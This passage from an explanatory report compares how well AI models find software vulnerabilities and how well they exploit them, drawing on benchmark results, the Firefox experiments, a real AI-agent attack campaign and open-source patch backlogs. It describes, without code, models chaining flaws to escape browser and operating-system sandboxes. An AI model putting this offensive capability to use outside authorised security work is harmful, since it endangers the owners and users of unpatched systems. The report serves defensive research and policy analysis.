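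The 13 static analysis reports, five of which were wrong, exposed another weakness of this kind of proof. Three systems relied mainly on matching the reports to crashes they had produced themselves. This let them confirm reports but not reject them, because an input that triggered the reported bug might exist even if they hadn't found it. The winning system also matched crashes to two of the false reports. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement assessed all 13 reports and got ten and nine right.

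The systems also rejected some real flaws in their own tests. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Another flaw, an arithmetic error, needed a sanitizer other than the usual one, and only one team's system handled it correctly.

### Validation in Codex Security and XBOW

Codex Security also tries to reproduce its findings but doesn't require proof before reporting them. If the attempt fails, the finding stays in the report as "unvalidated", with a log so an engineer can investigate further. OpenAI says this process helps reduce false positives but does not replace human review.

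The evidence behind a "validated" finding can range from a small test to an exploit. The model may extract a few lines of code and test them with generated inputs. It can also use a solver, a program that works out mathematically whether any input could satisfy a set of conditions. Testing a fragment can show that a safety check fails, but not that an outsider can reach that check. If customers give the service an environment tailored to their project, it can also test suspected flaws against the running system and, according to OpenAI, produce working proofs of concept.

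XBOW, a company that sells AI penetration testing, reports only flaws that its system has exploited. Such a product needs a validator, which checks whether an attack worked instead of relying on the AI agent's claim. Sims's standards indicate what a validator should look for. In cross-site scripting, an attacker makes a website run the attacker's script in another person's browser. Seeing the attacker's text on the page isn't enough, because the script has to run, so a validator could open the page in a browser and check whether it does. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch something for the attacker. A validator could require a marker from an internal page that outsiders cannot reach.

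Missing permission checks are harder to validate automatically because a page can look the same whether or not the person opening it should have access. Whoever or whatever validates the finding has to know who should have access. XBOW's *AI Pentesting Tools vs Automated Vulnerability Scanners* describes AI judging this from the page's contents and the user's role, so the proof again depends partly on interpretation. XBOW acknowledges that people may still need to assess some business rules and unusual system designs.

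XBOW advertises findings "without false positives", but the public record neither confirms nor refutes this. In the first half of 2025, the company submitted nearly 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform that passes security reports to software owners. The owners had confirmed and resolved 130 of them, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, a paper from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions. The others weren't necessarily wrong, since some may have been duplicates or still waiting for a fix.

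Reporting only proven flaws also leaves out some real ones. Suppose a validator in the opening example exploits 36 of the 45 real flaws found and none of the 95 false ones. The user receives 36 reports, all of them correct, but 14 of the program's 50 flaws go unreported, up from five.

### Does a flaw matter only if someone can exploit it?

Some security professionals would accept that loss, because a suspected flaw may be harmless in practice, for example if the feature is turned off. A working exploit removes that doubt for the system it runs on. OpenAI's engineers similarly write that "there's no better proof than a full end-to-end PoC", meaning a proof of concept that carries out the whole attack.

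Requiring an exploit also guards against exaggeration. Sims writes that AI-generated reports often give a severity of 9.8 out of 10 to something that may not be a vulnerability. Curl's experience supports this concern, since most of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities were real faults that the team considered harmless to security. A busy team choosing between two reports has good reason to start with the one that demonstrates an attack.

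Failing to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is harmless. The tester may have lacked time, skill or the right configuration, and an attacker can try again later with a better model. DARPA's finalists failed to trigger many flaws that were certainly there, including some that ordinary fuzzing could find.

A developer also needs less evidence to fix a flaw than a tester needs to exploit it. The developer can add a missing length check, for example, without knowing what an attacker might do with the overflow. Curl's maintainers had dealt with all but eleven of the 41 real problems from OSS-Scanner by the time Stenberg wrote about them, although the maintainers considered most of the problems harmless. In DARPA's final, three systems patched overflows in a program called shadowsocks without proof of those overflows. The same mistake appeared in five places in one function, and some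 of the systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five.

Some maintainers prefer to receive unproven findings. Anthropic normally reproduces each flaw before reporting it, but by May 2026 it had sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for them. Building exploits first would have delayed those reports and created code that attackers could steal and use.

A crash alone is sometimes not enough to guide a good repair. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair tools a crashing input for each of the competition's flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one tool's patches that had passed every automatic test, and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. More accurate systems tended to test patches against several crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a model review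 the fix. None of these methods requires an exploit that takes control of the program.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different decisions to make. A maintainer who can change the code mainly needs to know what is wrong with it. A company with thousands of machines and many unpatched flaws has to decide which to fix first, and an exploit tested on a copy can justify an emergency update. Despite the demand for proof, Sims asks only for evidence that supports the claim, not for an elaborate exploit in every case. To show that an overlong input can stop a program, a tester needs only an input that does so. To show that an attacker can run code, the tester has to demonstrate code running, and an isolated copy is enough unless the dispute is about how the live system is set up.

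## How well AI systems find flaws and how well they exploit them

In early 2026, AI models that could find serious flaws in well-tested software usually could not exploit them, but their ability to exploit flaws has been catching up quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, a public Anthropic model that preceded Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks but produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. In May, eight public models together fully exploited only one flaw in another test. By September, an OpenAI model could fully exploit every flaw in that test.

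### What each test measures

AI developers measure both abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticize existing benchmarks for counting a crash as a successful exploit, so that a model that stops at stage four scores the same as one that could take over the program. Their own benchmark records how far the agent gets with each flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and requires it to build an exploit. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scores finding a flaw and exploiting it separately.

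| Test | Flaws | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 in 188 software projects | The code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program | Four |
| ExploitGym | 898 in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel | The code, a description and a triggering input | Running code without permission to fetch a hidden string | Five |
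| ExploitBench | 41 in V8 | The code, a description and the fix, but no triggering input | Up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty lines to running code of the agent's choice | Four and five |
| BountyBench | 40 in web applications | Different information for each task | Separate pass marks for detecting, exploiting and patching | One to five |
| AgentXploit-Bench | 72 in 12 AI-agent projects | The code alone, a full description of the flaw, or the code and a running copy | Finding the flaw, exploiting it, or both in sequence | One, five, or the whole route |

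V8 runs web page scripts in Google Chrome, and the kernel is the core of an operating system. ExploitGym's hidden string is a marker like those described earlier. An AI judge also checks that the agent used the intended flaw to reach it.

CyberGym agents already know which flaw to look for, so their scores don't measure how well they discover flaws. ExploitBench supplies the fix, which points to the faulty lines, so nearly every model reaches them. Of the five benchmarks, only BountyBench and AgentXploit-Bench have tasks in which the agent must find a flaw that nobody has described to it.

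### Models that trigger flaws but cannot exploit them

GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview look almost equal on CyberGym. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview, gives that model 83%. Their results on ExploitBench differed widely. This table shows how many of 41 V8 flaws each model took to each level in the best of three attempts.

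| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside V8's sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The V8 sandbox keeps corrupted memory in the engine from affecting the rest of the program. Several public models could control memory inside the sandbox but could not escape it, while the weakest rarely got beyond triggering the flaw. GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding program.

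CyberGym could not show this difference because both models already scored close to its maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this ceiling effect caused some of the early confusion about how much better Mythos Preview was.

Most of the work in these exploits came after the flaw was triggered. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually gained its first control over V8's memory within about 40 turns (a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool use), but it needed between 110 and 200 turns to run code. Many of the other models' attempts stalled well before the 300-turn limit, so running out of turns does not fully explain their failures.

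ExploitGym produced a similar ranking across a wider range of software. With defences switched off and two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Opus 4.6 exploited 15, or less than 2%, although it had reproduced 67% of the flaws in CyberGym. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful cases with standard defences on, such as placing code at unpredictable locations in memory. Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21.

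### Why 85.6% and 39.5% are not directly comparable

In June 2026, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model for vetted users. Neowin reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym and 39.5% on ExploitGym. The tests use different collections of flaws, so the 46-point gap between the scores is not the share of flaws that the model could trigger but not exploit. A little over half of ExploitGym's flaws are in ordinary programs, and most of those come from CyberGym's collection. The rest are in V8 and the Linux kernel, where exploitation is harder.

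A perfect score is possible on CyberGym because every flaw has a known triggering input. It may not be possible on ExploitGym, since nobody has working exploits for all of its flaws and some may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym also gives agents the triggering input that CyberGym agents have to produce.

Even two scores on the same test can reflect different conditions. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of ExploitGym in Wang and colleagues' paper but 26% in the June comparison. A longer time limit may explain part of the increase, since OpenAI refers to a six-hour limit in its later results, instead of a two-hour one.

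Comparing GPT-5.5-Cyber with GPT-5.5 is more informative. The specialised model failed on 21% fewer CyberGym tasks and 18% fewer ExploitGym tasks, so by this measure it improved about equally on both. Its score rose more on ExploitGym (about 13.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 on CyberGym), but GPT-5.5 had much less room to improve on CyberGym. The larger rise is therefore weak evidence that the extra training mainly improved exploitation.

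Measuring the gap properly requires testing whether one model can both trigger and exploit the same flaws. In ExploitBench, which does this, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 37 flaws it triggered. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test on 21 Windows kernel flaws, all disclosed after the model's training data ended. Mythos crashed the system with 18 of them and built exploits for eight. In both tests, it exploited slightly under half of the flaws it triggered.

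### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic's work on Firefox provides the best-known comparison between two models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The model was therefore already useful for finding flaws.

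Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found. According to *Firefox 147*, another part of the online summary, the company later turned this experiment into a benchmark. The model being tested receives crashes in 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had discovered and works in a container with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Because the crashes are provided, the benchmark measures only exploitation.

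Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of a processor register, a partial success that can lead to an exploit. The 181 exploits are successful attempts rather than different flaws, and since there were only 50 categories of crash, many must have relied on the same ones.

The test was also easier than attacking a real browser. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues write that the target imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, "without the browser's process sandbox or other defense-in-depth mitigations". Against the real Firefox, an attacker would normally need another flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the rest of the computer. The result therefore shows a large improvement in one step of an attack, and does not mean that Mythos Preview could take over a computer through Firefox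 181 times.

The model could sometimes complete the remaining steps. Carlini and colleagues report that, in a separate case, the model combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Mythos Preview also found more flaws. Mozilla's Firefox 150 release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That is 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found, while the number of successful exploits rose 90-fold. The 12-fold figure is only a rough guide, because the models examined different versions of Firefox and may not have searched for the same amount of time.

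A better-controlled test by Anthropic shows the same pattern. The company ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, without telling them about any flaw, and graded the worst crash in each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 produced at most about 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and the newer Mythos Preview produced 595. At the top level, which requires full control over what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten.

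### When finding the flaw is harder

Exploiting a flaw is not always harder than finding it. The flaws in AgentXploit-Bench are in software for building AI agents, and many let an outsider read protected files or run commands without corrupting memory. Once someone understands such a flaw, exploiting it may take only a few requests.

Liang and colleagues used two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex. One traced data from outsiders through the code to find a possible attack, and the other tried the attack on an isolated copy.

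| Mode | What the agents had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis-only | Find the chosen flaw from the code, without running the program | 71.8% |
| Exploit-only | Exploit the flaw after receiving a full description | 88.0% |
| End-to-end | Find the flaw and then exploit it | 59.3% |

If the two steps succeeded independently, multiplying the first two rates would give an end-to-end rate of 63%, close to the measured 59.3%. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, the system failed on 29 flaws. It never found 20 of them, and it found the other nine but could not exploit them.

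The way the agents were organised also mattered. OpenAI's Codex, using the same model as a single agent, succeeded on 38.4% of the flaws, or 46.3% when it could use as much text as the two-agent system. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which Codex opened a file containing a flaw that could have sent a user's password to an attacker's server, then moved on. Codex did not connect the line that added the password with the fact that an outsider could choose the server. The two-agent system recorded that connection and passed it to its second agent.

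BountyBench similarly separates detection from exploitation and adds patching as a third task. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later and harder test from some of the same researchers, requires agents to both find and exploit an undisclosed flaw. It tested five agents on 13 Android apps. The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, broke a security rule in 54% of the apps when it could install a malicious app on the victim's phone, but in only 17% as a remote attacker with an ordinary account. Access to the source code raised the success rate across all five agents only slightly, from 28.8% to 32.8%.

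These results suggest that whether AI systems are better at finding flaws or exploiting them depends on the kind of software. Exploiting a memory flaw in a hardened browser takes a long series of steps, each of which can fail. A missing permission check, like the one in the online shop described earlier, can be hard to find but may take only one request to exploit.

Models that are good at exploitation also seem to find flaws along the way. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview fetched the hidden string 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of 210 cases. Some agents noticed a more useful flaw near the original one, while others decided the original was unexploitable and searched elsewhere.

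### Can developers train one ability without the other?

The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but is well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic has tried to limit Opus 5's ability to exploit flaws, and says it avoided training the model directly on offensive security tasks.

The training choice may not explain the whole difference. Opus 5 is also cheaper and generally less capable, and Lee and Brumley found that less capable Anthropic models fell behind most at the later steps of an exploit. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on offensive tasks.

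Opus 5 can still write exploits, even though its developer avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Opus 5's scores as 70% on ExploitBench and 22.0% on ExploitGym, where Mythos 5 scored 28.4%. According to Epoch AI, the public ExploitBench leaderboard averages the share of 16 steps that a model completes, so a score is not the percentage of flaws it fully exploited. A model that never got past V8's sandbox could complete at most nine steps, or 56%. Opus 5 must therefore have got past the sandbox on some flaws, an improvement on Opus 4.7, which failed to do so in every ordinary attempt.

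Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for exploitation. It started with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and trained it further to find unknown flaws, build exploits and refuse fewer security requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol still performed better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, and used less text to solve the tasks. The difference shrank when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so the standard limit may have limited it more.

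Extra training helped GPT-5.6-Cyber outperform Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding unknown flaws and demonstrating their worst effects. Sol scored higher on a test that rewarded both finding flaws and writing good reports. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on that test because its reports were shorter.

The ExploitBench result is discouraging for a developer who wants a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them. Sol could already match or beat the specialised model on a difficult exploitation test, so leaving out the final round of training would not have removed the ability. Sol's own training may have included some security work, and the comparison can't show how much that contributed to its skill. But building an exploit relies heavily on reading unfamiliar code, running experiments and learning from failures, all of which a good programming model needs. Developers can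 train a model to refuse exploitation requests, which restricts its use of the ability without removing it.

### How quickly the gap is closing

AI systems improved first at reproducing vulnerabilities. According to *Section 3*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% on CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored only slightly higher, at 85.6%, and differences between the strongest models on this test now mean much less than they did.

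Exploitation scores then rose within months. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A perfect score means full exploits for all 41 flaws, whether the score counts steps or completed exploits. Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 30.3% for Sol. Scores had risen even faster on CVE-Bench, a set of serious flaws in web applications. According to CERT-EU, the best agents exploited 13% of them at first, and an OpenAI model reached 90% less than a year later.

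Part of this improvement may come from memory, because ExploitBench's flaws date from 2024 onwards and a newer model's training data may include descriptions of them. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published instructions while exploiting a few older Linux flaws. OpenAI had the same concern about Astra's perfect score and built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

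Astra's success rate on those flaws was 39.0%, while Sol's was 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits. The fall from 100% to 39.0% can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because the agents also had to attack official Chrome releases, and some of the flaws may not allow code execution. Astra still succeeded at least three times as often as Sol on flaws that neither was likely to have memorised. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

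Expert testers gave Astra harder targets with their defences in place. It found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. Anthropic's Firefox benchmark, published five months earlier, had left out the sandbox that such an attack has to escape. In a hardened operating system, Astra used several new flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

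The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it has almost disappeared for well-known flaws in V8. The best model tested exploited fewer than half of the new flaws, so the gap probably remains for those, although nobody knows how many were exploitable.

### What the scores leave out

Like the recall figures discussed earlier, a success rate usually doesn't measure false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked all five reports that their system produced for one project. Two described flaws covered by the test, one described another real security problem, and two were wrong, but five reports are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

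Tests that look for crashes also miss many flaws. Lee and Brumley found that mistakes in V8's compiler, the part that translates scripts into faster code, rarely cause a crash, so a model may understand one and still get no credit for triggering it. The Android researchers checked both for general problems, such as crashes and leaked secrets, and for violations of each app's own rules. All 124 successful attacks broke an app-specific rule, and none set off a general check.

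Scores depend on persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often judged a flaw unexploitable early and gave up. In AgentXploit-Bench, Codex declared itself finished without success in 92 of 216 runs, usually with much of its allowance unused. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examines this problem by comparing agents that stop when they choose with agents that must continue from a summary of their work. When Lee and Brumley added prompts telling agents to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control of V8's memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to 8.

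None of the five main benchmarks covers stage six or seven. The agents work on isolated copies, often with the source code, and in ExploitGym they can reset the target after a failed attempt. An attacker on a live system may have only one chance before a crash alerts the owner. Liang and colleagues tested seven of their successful attacks against ten standard rules from a web firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. Four of the seven triggered at least one rule.

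## What attackers and defenders gain from each capability

An attacker can have more work left than a defender after a scanner finds a flaw. Suppose a scanner reports a missing length check in a web browser. The browser's developers can add the check using only the report. An attacker still has to trigger the flaw, gain control of the browser's memory and escape its sandbox.

An input that crashes the browser helps both sides a little more. The developers can use it to confirm the flaw, check that their fix stops the crash, and test later versions in case the flaw returns. The attacker no longer has to work out how to trigger the flaw, and may be able to use the input to crash other people's browsers.

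A working exploit helps an attacker far more than it helps the software's developers. It may persuade the developers to release an emergency update, and it lets them test whether a temporary defence, such as a firewall rule, blocks the attack, but they could fix the flaw without it. For the attacker, the exploit removes most of the remaining work and stays useful until the last vulnerable machine is updated.

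The gap is smaller for other flaws and other owners. The online shop's missing permission check takes one request to exploit, so a report about it is almost an exploit. A company that runs someone else's software usually can't repair it, so its options after a report are to turn off the affected feature, restrict who can reach it, or wait for the supplier.

### Why detection might favour defenders

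If owners can repair a flaw faster than attackers can build an exploit for it, a tool that only reports flaws helps owners more than attackers. Owners can also scan new code before release, when outsiders have no copy. CERT-EU says many software companies underinvested in security for decades, leaving flaws that nobody found because searching was too expensive. Cheap detection lets owners find and repair those flaws, and CERT-EU describes each repair as permanent.

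Attack records partly support this view. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 1,061 published flaws discovered with AI tools and found evidence of real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is roughly the rate for published flaws in general, according to *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026). So far, then, attackers have not singled out the flaws that AI finds.

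The small share of published flaws that attackers have exploited could still grow, because many of these flaws had been public for only a few months. The small share also weakens the case for detection, because if attackers ignore almost all published flaws, most fixes don't prevent an attack.

### From a report or a patch to an exploit

The argument for detection depends on exploits remaining hard to build, but AI is making them easier to build. In AgentXploit-Bench, agents succeeded far more often when they started with a full description of the flaw, which a good scanner report provides. A tool that stops at detection may therefore leave little work for a second, less restricted model that builds the exploit.

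Attackers can also use a published fix to write an exploit. CERT-EU writes that they can have one within days if they compare the old and new code and then use AI to write it. Large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install an update, because they have to test it and plan how to reverse it. Attackers also need only one working exploit, while defenders have to check every finding and fix each real vulnerability correctly.

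In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a venture capital firm's newsletter article, Ezra and Zhang (2026) relay an example from the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server used in schools and offices. The agents built a test lab and wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. When the full campaign began the next morning, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

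The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download, so limits on the strongest American models would not have stopped them. The operator also didn't need AI to discover anything, because public information about the two flaws was enough. One campaign isn't enough to tell how often this works, but it shows that four days can be too long to wait before installing an update.

### Attack and repair on nonpublic flaws

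Both arguments depend on how hard attack is compared with repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two on flaws whose solutions were not public. AI agents had up to three hours per task to submit either an exploit or a repair for the same flaw.

The study used five software environments. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unfixed. They built the fifth, a variant of a protocol. Programs with fixed rules, not AI judges, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working. The table shows averages across seven combinations of model and agent software.

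| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Attack scored higher than repair in three of the five environments, and repair scored higher in the other two. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 for attack and 0.233 for repair. Heldt and colleagues caution that the two scores use different scales, so equal scores for attack and repair do not represent equal achievements. They also chose software they knew well, so the five environments are not a representative sample.

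A larger comparison covered 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it successfully attacked, 175 to 161, but that difference could be due to chance. An attack passed if it reproduced the flaw's observable effects, which is closer to triggering a flaw than to taking control of a machine. These results therefore don't show that full exploits are easier to produce than repairs.

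Many repairs were weaker than they first appeared. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%), although some of those checks examined unfinished work. On the nonpublic flaws, agents reported a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but nine of those repairs received less than full marks.

In a further experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each patch. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. A repair that broke the program also counted as an attacker win, so attackers did not necessarily get past 115 patches. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the patch and found another attack that worked, so a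 faulty patch can reveal a flaw without fixing it.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much each side gains from knowing a flaw's location, a basic part of any scanner report. Location hints raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three environments and made no difference in the other two. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, hints improved one of nine repairs. Of seven attacks, one improved, two got worse and four stayed the same. These results fit the view that reports help owners more than attackers, but there is far too little data to settle the question.

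### What minus seven days means

The usual real-world measure of whether attackers or defenders move faster is time-to-exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

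The number of days is negative if attackers used the flaw before its patch came out. If they begin using one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is minus seven days, but anyone who installs the second patch within two weeks of its release is safe from that attack. A mean alone therefore can't show that attackers often exploit flaws "a week before a patch even exists", which is how Czarniak (2026) interprets the figure in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, also from Mandiant. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority.

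The mean time to exploit was already falling before AI models could write difficult exploits. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five for 2023. It attributes the fall to five days to attackers using n-days sooner after disclosure and to zero-days making up much of the total.

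A larger share of zero-days lowers the mean time to exploit even if nobody builds exploits any faster. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, or 70%, were zero-days. An earlier analysis on the Google Cloud blog put the share at 58% for flaws from 2018 and 2019. Even in those years, attackers exploited two flaws within hours of a patch. Zero-days did not surge in 2025, when Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 90 exploited, compared with 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024.

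The negative figure also gives no information about exploits derived from patches, because nobody can study a patch before it exists. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes most successful break-ins to human and organisational failures.

Data from 2026 give more reason to suspect that AI is speeding up exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In VulnCheck's data, the typical delay between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers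 Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*. Both changes are what one would expect if AI were helping people turn public information into exploits, but other explanations would also fit, including a change in which flaws people report.

Companies also measure different sets of flaws. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The difference between this finding and VulnCheck's 80 days therefore doesn't show that exploitation suddenly sped up.

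### The repair backlog

Detection helps defenders only if someone repairs the flaw and users install the fix. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers through Project Glasswing, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

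Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and others were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Maintainers had still not cleared the backlog by 2 November, when Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities in 680 projects. They had patched 629 of them, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, though, and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that do not exist.

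VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 repairs and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

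Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies being able to change the code themselves, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Glasswing's partners also find and fix flaws in their own products without listing them publicly. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), they verified at least 129,000 between April and July, so the dashboard covers only a small part of the project.

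The people who run the software must then install each repair. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. According to a Moody's study, even flaws that attackers are known to use take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

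A long list of unpatched flaws is dangerous because an attacker who stole it could skip the search for targets and would only have to work out which entries were real. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, most of which the company had not yet reported to maintainers. To limit the risk, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a fingerprint computed from the finding's details that lets others check them later without revealing them now.

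Two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites, leaked before a patch came out in October 2026. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch, and that working attacks followed within three days.

Secrecy also loses its value when other people find the same flaws. The number of duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two in early September to 1,670 in early November, according to VulnCheck's table. Anthropic updates the list in batches, so part of the increase may reflect the timing of updates. Patrick Garrity, who compiled the table, argues that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to discover and fix them first. If other defenders can rediscover these flaws, attackers probably can too.

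Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible extension if a maintainer is working on a fix. Shorter deadlines reduce the time during which only a few people know about a flaw, but they will also expose more unfixed flaws unless repairs speed up.

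### Giving defenders a head start

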